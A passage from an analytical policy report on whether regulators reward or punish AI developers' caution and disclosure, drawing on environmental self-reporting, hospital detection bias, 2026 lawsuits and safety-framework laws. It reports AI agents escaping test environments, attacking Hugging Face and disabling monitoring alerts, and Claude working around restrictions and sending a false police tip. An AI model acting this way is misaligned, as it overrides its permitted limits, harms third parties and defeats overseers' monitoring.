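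Toffel and Short used a different method and found a smaller effect. They compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with more than 19,000 that had not, all regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, the same number of violations and the same enforcement record in each of the two years before it reported. They then followed the facilities for up to five years and found that disclosers had 17% fewer inspections than they would otherwise have had.

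Matching can remove only the differences that a researcher measures. A company that hires a better environmental manager may start auditing, report old violations and repair its equipment in the same year, and inspectors may respond to the repairs rather than to the report. Toffel and Short found no difference in inspection trends between the two groups before disclosure, which reduces this concern but does not rule it out. The distinction may not matter much to a company deciding whether to report, because in either case there is no sign that inspectors generally punished the companies that came forward.

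The two studies differ on companies with bad records. Stafford found that these companies gained most from reporting themselves, because their estimated chance of an inspection fell from about 15% to almost nothing. Toffel and Short found that disclosure reduced inspections by 23% at facilities with clean records and made no detectable difference at the rest. Their result is probably the better guide, because they covered a different law and a longer period, and their comparison did not depend on state immunity laws. Inspectors seem to have interpreted a report in light of what they already knew about the company.

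This would have been a sensible policy. Toffel and Short also counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. After facilities with clean records reported themselves, their releases fell by 23% compared with similar facilities that did not report. Releases did not clearly fall at self-reporting facilities with poor records. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version of the study, also concludes that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that reported, and that their improved compliance justified this.

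Toffel and Short explain the inspectors' response by the risk a company takes when it reports a violation. A company with much worse problems may be afraid to draw attention to itself, whereas any company can adopt a code of conduct, so a code does little to distinguish good companies from bad ones. By this reasoning, Alder would earn less trust from its ban than from reporting the times customers had broken it.

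### Small violations and strategic reports

Companies mostly used the EPA's Audit Policy to report minor problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Over 90% of the disclosed violations involved reporting and record-keeping. The disclosed cases were less likely to involve emissions than the cases the EPA found.

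*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found a similar pattern by comparing 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that the authorities had caught. The companies that disclosed were larger and tended to report paperwork failures more than illegal emissions or permit breaches. The records are therefore useful for learning how regulators treat a company that admits to filing a form late, but they provide little evidence about admissions of serious violations such as poisoning a river, which the Audit Policy would probably exclude anyway.

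Pfaff and Sanchirico also suspected that some companies reported small violations to distract regulators from large ones. If a report reduces inspections by as much as Stafford estimates, a company could report a missing label and then dump waste while inspectors were less likely to visit. Stafford considered this a real possibility but a small problem at the time, because so few companies reported anything. In 2001, regulators caught violations at about 100 in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities, while only five in 10,000 disclosed one. The drop in accidental releases that Toffel and Short found also suggests that most companies with clean records were not using reports as a distraction.

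The two studies of why companies report reached different conclusions. Stafford found that facilities with frequent inspections were more likely to disclose, as one would expect if they feared an inspector would soon find the violation. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. However, it compared companies that disclosed only with companies that had been caught, so it could easily have missed an effect that would appear in a comparison with companies regulators normally ignore.

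### Financial fraud and illegal exports

Self-reporting has not always helped companies. In 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set out how it would treat companies that reported misconduct and cooperated. *A Regime Shift in the SEC Enforcement Cooperation Program*, by Leone, Li and Liu, cites a 2012 study by Files which found that cooperating could leave companies worse off. The paper contrasts this with the Justice Department's leniency programme for price-fixing, which has broken up many cartels since 1993.

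One likely reason is how certain the reward is. The first cartel member to confess can escape prosecution altogether. In its 2001 statement, the SEC listed what it would consider but promised no particular reduction, so a company that cooperated gave investigators evidence without knowing what it would get in return. The companies that cooperated may also have had more serious misconduct to explain, so Files's result does not prove that cooperation itself hurt them.

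The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, offers a more definite reward for self-reporting. Under guidelines it revised in September 2024, the starting penalty for an ordinary violation is up to the value of the transaction, or up to half that value if the exporter reported the violation voluntarily. For the most serious violations, the starting penalty is up to the legal maximum, or up to half that maximum after a voluntary report.

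A 50% reduction may not be enough to persuade the exporter to report. If the bureau has a 20% chance of discovering the shipment, the expected penalty for staying silent is $200,000, less than the $500,000 the exporter might pay after reporting. How often a report leads to any penalty matters more. The bureau has said it closes most voluntary disclosures with a warning letter or no action. If only one report in ten led to the $500,000 penalty, reporting would cost an expected $50,000 and would be the better choice.

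That doesn't show that the bureau treats exporters that report themselves better than others. Many voluntary disclosures concern technical errors, which might have led to a warning letter however the bureau learned of them. A fair test would compare self-reported violations with equally minor ones that the bureau discovered itself.

In April 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's head of enforcement, announced that if a company found a significant possible violation and deliberately chose not to report it, the bureau would count that decision against the company. Until then, such a company had risked losing only the penalty reduction for reporting. The 2024 guidelines include the new rule, which brings the system closer to the one Arlen and Kraakman recommended, in which a company that fails to report pays more than one that does. But the rule also creates a risk for companies with thorough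 internal audits. A company that never looks for violations can't deliberately conceal what it finds, so the rule works best if the bureau also expects companies to look.

### Hospitals that look harder find more

Hospitals provide the strongest evidence that an authority can penalize careful institutions without meaning to. After major surgery, some patients develop blood clots in their legs or lungs. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital that scans more patients will find more clots. Researchers call this *detection bias*, or surveillance bias, in which differences in how hard people look for a problem appear as differences in how common it is.

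Two hypothetical hospitals show how the bias can reverse a ranking:

| | Hospital that scans often | Hospital that scans rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clots per 1,000 patients | 10 | 12 |
| Share of clots that staff find | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | 9 | 6 |

The first hospital is safer, but its recorded rate is 50% higher.

*Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) looked for this pattern in Medicare records of about 955,000 operations on older patients at 2,786 hospitals. It divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, while the group that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots. These rates are adjusted for how ill the patients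 were.

Doctors at a hospital with many clots have more reason to order scans, so the clots could also be causing the scanning. But this would not easily explain why, in the same study, hospitals with better facilities and accreditation recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8 at the hospitals that ranked lowest on these features. The better-equipped hospitals also gave preventive treatment slightly more reliably, to 95.5% of eligible patients compared with 93.3%, which should not cause more clots. They may have had sicker patients in ways that the records missed, but more thorough scanning is at least as likely an explanation.

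Detection bias becomes a penalty when an authority ties payments to the recorded rate. In October 2014 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, began cutting payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for harm to patients during their stay. The score combined certain infections with other complications, including blood clots after surgery.

*Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Rajaram, Chung and colleagues, 2015) examined the first year of these penalties. Medicare penalized 721 of 3,284 hospitals (22%), including 24% of those accredited by the main American accrediting body and 14% of the rest. The researchers also gave each hospital one point for each of eight features associated with quality. Medicare penalized 37 of the 55 hospitals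 with all eight points (67%) and 53 of the 422 with none (13%). Hospitals with more points did better on nine of ten other published measures of quality.

This comes closer than any of the environmental studies to showing that an authority penalized careful institutions more often, but Rajaram and colleagues did not measure how hard each hospital had looked for complications. Hospitals with the most points were often large teaching hospitals that took the most difficult cases, and Medicare's score may not have adjusted for this properly. Some may also have had more infections. Together, the two hospital studies make it likely that detection bias is part of the explanation, but they don't show how large a part.

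This could happen without any official distrusting or disliking careful hospitals, because Medicare applied one formula to all hospitals, and the formula treated a clot that a hospital found through extra scanning the same as one it had failed to prevent. The Audit Policy addresses the same problem by taking into account how a violation came to light, so a factory that finds a leak in its own audit pays a smaller penalty than one that waits for an inspector to find it.

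A single programme can contain both kinds of rule. Toffel and Short mention one in which the American workplace safety regulator exempts companies from routine inspections if they have comprehensive safety programmes and low injury rates. Requiring a safety programme rewards care, but requiring low injury rates could work against a company that encourages its workers to report every minor injury.

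### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these studies includes an AI developer, and AI lacks several of the conditions that helped companies in them. Environmental regulators inspected factories routinely, so a factory could earn fewer inspections. American law provides for no routine inspections of AI developers, so a cautious developer has little to be excused from. The violations in the studies were also breaches of detailed rules, and an inspector could judge how serious a missing form was. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filter, the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the failure was.

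In the environmental studies, the authority also wanted what the companies were offering, so the findings give no reason to expect that a government customer such as the Department of War will reward a firm for refusing what it asks.

We may learn least from these records about the most important reports from AI developers, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the serious breach at Hugging Face. Under a policy like the EPA's, a violation with serious consequences would not qualify for the reduction, so lenient treatment of paperwork errors doesn't show that a regulator would be lenient about such an incident.

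Detection bias is easier to apply to AI developers, because it requires only that an authority compare totals. Suppose 1,000 customers misuse Birch's model each year and another 1,000 misuse a competitor's. Birch's reviewers catch 600 of them, while the competitor has few reviewers and catches 100. If both companies publish their figures, Birch will appear to have six times as much misuse as its competitor. An authority relying on those figures would investigate Birch first, and Birch could make itself look better by reviewing fewer accounts.

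## Are permissive AI developers left alone?

In 2026, authorities in Europe and the United States investigated or sued two developers over failures of technical control. Elon Musk's company xAI had given the public a tool that made undressed images of real people, and OpenAI had lost control of agents that broke into other organizations' computers. Being permissive did not protect either company. But the authorities acted only after the harm had happened, and most were not the ones that had objected to Anthropic's written limits.

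### Grok's images of real people

xAI built its chatbot, Grok, into Musk's social network, X. In December 2025, Grok began letting all users create and edit images, according to a lawsuit by Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users found that they could post a photograph of someone and have Grok undress that person. At least 23,000 of the resulting images showed child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

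| Authority | Action | Possible or actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Investigation of X, January 2026 | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission | Investigation of X | No decision by December 3 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection lawsuits, November 23 | Pending |

The British details come from Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By March, French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

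The European investigation tests the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it in the reports.

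X's silence about Grok did not prevent an investigation, but it may have delayed one. If X had published a weak assessment of Grok, the Commission could have disputed it before anyone misused the image tool. The lack of a decision so far doesn't show that the Commission is lenient. Such cases are slow and, as Vergnolle notes, the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the act less.

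In its lawsuit, Virginia accuses the Musk companies of removing industry-standard safeguards and marketing a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," the state argues. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month by the end of the year. If Virginia is right, Grok had too few safeguards for its developer to be a good example of one that relied on them.

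Grok did have a written rule. In January X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In July xAI filed its first lawsuit against a user, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). xAI was therefore using its rule to blame users while other plaintiffs were blaming the company.

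The American states objected to the lack of safeguards behind this rule, not to the rule itself, which prohibited only what was already illegal. Grok resembles a version of Alder that has a ban but barely enforces it. Its case suggests that an unenforced ban gives a developer little protection once the harm becomes public.

### The European ban on "nudification" apps

The EU also responded by banning AI tools that undress people in photographs. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A July amendment added it to the AI Act, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

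Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was the best response, since the EU could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. But the ban does hold permissive and cautious developers to the same rule. A company that attracted users by letting them undress people in images loses that advantage over companies that already refused, which have little to change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other large group of official actions concerned OpenAI. In July about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. They gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

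State attorneys general responded first. Fifteen states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a state investigation on August 21. It also described a multistate letter telling OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were under control.

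California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI announced the incident. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that many people share. It is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and take any profits from the alleged violations.

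This lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes or omits them during experiments. The lawsuits over ChatGPT are a better test of what happens to a developer that releases widely:

- **Florida** began a criminal inquiry in April 2026 and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1.
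- **A coalition of 42 state attorneys general** sent OpenAI a subpoena in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026).
- **Eight more states** filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit before safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The Department of War had accepted OpenAI as a classified supplier in February, but by November the company faced claims from at least ten states.

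### OpenAI's own words in the California complaint

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* draws on OpenAI's own statements in four ways.

First, the complaint treats OpenAI's warnings as evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade", and the complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". In *Yates v. Avco*, a court similarly treated an employer's harassment policy as evidence that the employer could foresee harassment.

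Second, the complaint compares OpenAI's conduct with its promises. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California says those statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its internal policies. These include its published safety document, the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

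Third, California's complaint cites two reports that OpenAI published after the attack, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

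Finally, the complaint uses OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

California also objected to what OpenAI had withheld. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with some public information, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. California therefore penalizes OpenAI both for what it published and for what it withheld, so a developer could conclude either that it should publish less or that it should withhold less.

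OpenAI probably couldn't have avoided the lawsuit by publishing less. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agents, and Hugging Face published its own account of the attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident by referring to both OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's report. Three of its 16 requests cite the OpenAI post, and another cites a Reuters article. Without the post, Alabama would have had fewer specific leads but could still have asked most of its questions.

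In separate requests, Alabama asks OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing and to provide the related documents. As with Birch's review files, a company has more to hand over when its staff write down their concerns.

Public statements are especially useful to prosecutors, who can cite them without an inside source. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges OpenAI's and Altman's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else only "upon information and belief". Public statements also matter under consumer protection law, which a company can break by misleading the public. These lawsuits penalize alleged deception rather than caution, but they still give developers a reason to promise less.

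Promising less may protect a developer from one legal claim, but it doesn't excuse a dangerous product. Virginia, for example, could sue over Grok's design and marketing even though X's risk reports had never assessed Grok. The state did not need a detailed safety framework to argue that xAI had harmed consumers.

There is little sign that California gave OpenAI credit for its reports. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. According to Headwaters Wire, the company also announced on September 25 that it was pausing training of its most capable models. California served its subpoena during the pause, which ended on October 1. A pause of less than a week was a weak reason for leniency, but an authority would normally want to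 encourage such detailed reports.

### Did authorities single out OpenAI?

Pusateri complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Johnson's article gives this some support. It cites testimony to Congress that many leading developers mainly monitor their test models with other AI systems or restrain them with written prompts.

Anthropic is the closest comparison. On October 9 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

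In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026).

The Australian government made a similar complaint about OpenAI. In June, one of the company's agents breached a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials in Philadelphia, Canberra and California all complained about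 late or incomplete disclosure, and none of them seems to have thought that the companies disclosed too much.

California had a good reason to sue OpenAI first, because a coordinated attack on another company is much more harmful than a false tip that police software treated as spam. A federal investigation may have covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cites reports at the end of September of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, and the New York Post's headline about it named Anthropic.

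Private plaintiffs also sued both companies, along with Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI subsidiary. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face and lists four more incidents. Two involve OpenAI, including the Australian breach. The other two are Claude's false tip and its access to vote data that the state of Georgia kept behind a paywall.

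Both companies had published reports on their agents' misbehaviour. OpenAI had released 19 cases by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Their incidents may be prominent in the complaint because the companies had disclosed so much, as with the hospitals that scanned most for blood clots, or because their agents caused so many incidents. To tell which, an authority would have to search the records of all five companies equally thoroughly.

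### Early objections and late ones

An authority can contest a written limit as soon as a developer publishes it, because the text states what the developer will refuse. It can usually contest a safeguard only after the safeguard fails. Officials could not have learned from Grok's terms how easily it would undress people in images, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the company's test environment before the agents escaped from it.

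Authorities don't always object early, even when they can. The Department of War accepted Anthropic's two bans for two years before it wanted them removed. Authorities can also sometimes act on a weak safeguard before it leads to serious harm, as the Commerce Department tried to do with Fable 5 after Amazon reported a bypass.

| Developer and conduct | How quickly officials acted | Consequence by early December 2026 |
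|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal to drop two military limits | One day after its public statement | Government-wide exclusion, which a court later blocked in part |
| Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 | Three days after release | Export controls on two models for 18 days |
| xAI's image tool | Ofcom investigated within about a month, and two states sued after 11 months | Lawsuits pending and no European decision |
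| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Alabama investigated within about a month, and California sued after four | Lawsuit pending |

More authorities acted against the permissive developers. Dozens of states investigated OpenAI, while one national administration acted against Anthropic over its military limits. These counts are not a fair comparison of rates, because ChatGPT's enormous number of users gives OpenAI more opportunities to cause harm and more states a reason to intervene.

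The immediate consequences were worse for Anthropic, which lost government business and faced estimated losses of billions of dollars before any judge had considered its objections. By contrast, Virginia, Oregon and California must prove their cases before a court can order penalties.

The final cost to OpenAI could still be large. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models, or requiring it to give up profits, might cost more than either penalty.

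The difference in severity seems to depend more on the authorities' powers than on their opinion of caution. The president, the Department of War and the Commerce Department could each act immediately, before Anthropic had a chance to respond. State attorneys general mostly enforce consumer protection law, which is slower and lets the accused company defend itself first.

Anthropic's written limits did not exempt it from liability if its products caused harm, so a cautious developer can face both an early dispute over its limits and a later penalty for a failure. The two groups of actions therefore do not necessarily cancel each other out. Penalties for harm favour the cautious developer only if its caution makes harm less likely.

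In the earlier worked example, writing a limit down cost the developer 45 and staying silent cost 35, because both methods were equally likely to lead to harm. If relying on a safeguard alone raised the chance of harm from 10% to more than about 13.3%, staying silent would cost more. But fines for harm can come years later. A developer that cared half as much about those fines as about an immediate dispute would still prefer to stay silent until that chance reached about 16.7%.

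## Do firms become less cautious, or only quieter?

A developer that expects trouble from a written limit can abandon it, but it may be easier to keep refusing the same customers without saying so, or to reword the limit so generally that nobody could prove a breach. Since January 2026, a California law has affected this choice by requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety promises and allowing the state to fine them for breaking those promises.

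### Two laws that make promises binding

A *safety framework* is a developer's published document saying how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Leading developers began writing these voluntarily, and California's SB 53 made them compulsory for companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, shows that each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages models that might evade oversight inside the company.

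New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
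| Deadline for explaining a major change to the framework | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Neither law specifies how dangerous a model may be or which precautions are good enough. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summarized California's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

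This could favour vague promises. Suppose Alder's framework commits it to 20 specific procedures, such as giving outside experts 30 days to test each model, and each procedure has a 5% chance of going wrong in a given year. Alder should expect one violation a year, at a cost of up to $1 million. Birch carries out the same procedures and fails just as often, but its framework promises only to "assess risks and take appropriate measures". A prosecutor would struggle to show that Birch had violated its framework.

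The laws limit how little a developer can disclose. It can't skip any of the ten topics, and it may not mislead the public about its risks or its compliance, although both laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act requires detail, which leaves less room for generalities. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the act also lets a state regulator write further rules, which could specify how much detail is enough. But a developer can change its framework and wait up to 30 days to explain the change.

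The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A company that size has more to fear from the embarrassment of an official finding and from other plaintiffs who could use the finding. The California Attorney General's complaint over the Hugging Face attack already uses OpenAI's own policies against the company, though the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53.

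### OpenAI's disputed promise

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model reached this level, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway.

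The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of omitting some required safeguards. The group read the framework as saying that a "High" cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. OpenAI answered that it needed these only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure a model's independence and relied on substitute tests.

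OpenAI's caution exposed it to this accusation. If it had waited for definitive evidence before rating the model "High", nobody could have argued that the framework required the extra safeguards. OpenAI then relied on the framework's ambiguity in its defence, which it could not have done if the wording had been precise. Another developer's lawyers could conclude that they should keep their own framework vague.

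But the Midas Project had a fair complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, which SB 53 would have let it do. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

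### What lawyers tell developers

Safety reports of this kind, often called *system cards*, describe how a developer tested a model and what weaknesses it found. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains how these reports have become evidence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT extensively. The parents cite OpenAI's documents to argue that the company knew of the risk, while OpenAI cites them to show that it tested the model and added safeguards.

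A system card can help a developer as well as hurt it. Business Law Today warns that a court may treat a published weakness as an admission, and advises companies to record how they evaluated and responded to each one. A developer that follows this advice will probably become more careful. A company that publishes a weakness and does nothing about it is at risk, but it could also protect itself by not publishing.

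Other advice favours vagueness more directly. In *Shamoon v. GM*, investors sued General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise, after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had described its cars as both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court rejected the claim about "fully driverless", because investors would have taken the phrase to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. It let the claim about "Level 4" proceed, because an engineering standard defines that term. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, conclude that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements. They advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "every", and note that courts often dismiss general claims about safety as *puffery*, meaning praise too vague to test.

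Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, and the court compared that account with what regulators later learned, so this was hardly a case of a company suffering for its candour. Still, a lawyer reviewing a framework can't know which of its precise statements will turn out to be wrong, and general wording is an easy way to reduce that risk.

The law sometimes rewards good records too. *The Documentation Paradox*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the bank lawyer Patrick Meson, cites a Texas law that gives companies a defence if they can show they followed a recognized standard for managing AI risks. Meson nevertheless recommends setting up office software to create fewer lasting records. That advice concerns automatic meeting transcripts, not safety tests, but following it would leave less of a record when an engineer raises a concern in a meeting.

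SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, so they can't go silent about the gravest dangers. It defines these risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Much of what system cards contain falls well below that threshold. The GPT-5.5 card, for example, reported that the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor at refusing harmful requests that included an image. Business Law Today suggests that someone could use those scores against a company that built a companion app on the model, even though OpenAI called the differences statistically insignificant. OpenAI could probably stop publishing such results without breaking SB 53.

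Legal advice is evidence of what lawyers expect their clients to fear, but it doesn't show what the clients did. The frameworks themselves are a better source for that.

### Competition or legal exposure?

All three leading American developers have made their frameworks more conditional. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California did not enact SB 53 until September 2025, so the prospect of fines probably does not explain either change.

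Anthropic later made a more dramatic change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

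Defence Secretary Hegseth's threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk probably did not cause the company to drop the pledge, although both happened on the same day. Anthropic could hardly have rewritten its main safety document that quickly. Dropping the pledge also gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, and Anthropic kept the two military bans he wanted removed.

SB 53 is a more plausible cause. It had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier, and under it a broken promise to pause could lead to a fine. But a company worried mainly about fines would have weakened every promise an outsider could check, whereas one worried about competitors would have weakened the promises that could make it lose its lead, especially a promise to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains sections on the timing and contents of risk reports and on how much access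 outside reviewers get. California requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so Anthropic had to write something about this, but a company trying to avoid checkable promises would have kept it short.

Anthropic attributed the change to competition. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* describes the company as now promising only to match its rivals' safety efforts. The contents of the policy support Anthropic's explanation, although a company might rather blame its rivals than admit that it feared a fine.

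Anthropic said publicly that it was giving up the pledge, so it did not become quieter. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the critic thezvi, gives the company credit for this, arguing that openly breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. After that change, Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, compared with four versions between 2023 and 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The dates alone don't show whether the company is keeping a legally binding document accurate or adjusting its promises to suit each new model.

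### Banks that refused gun and oil companies

Banking offers a better test, because Texas penalized banks for written lending restrictions and economists measured what followed. In September 2021 the state barred its local governments from hiring banks that restricted lending to firearms or oil and gas companies. Local governments need banks to underwrite their bonds, which involves buying newly issued bonds and reselling them to investors.

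Texas had a reason to object, since oil and gas are among its main industries and a state may prefer not to pay companies that avoid them. But the banks' lending policies did not affect how well they sold a city's bonds, so the law went beyond choosing a suitable supplier.

Five of the largest underwriters left the Texas market. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they were JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Fidelity, and they had underwritten about 35% of the debt. In *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, Garrett and Ivanov (2022) found that borrowers that had relied on these underwriters became less likely to auction their bonds and more likely to negotiate with a single bank, and that they got worse prices. The remaining banks faced less competition and sold the bonds to investors in more, smaller trades, which can make the process more expensive.

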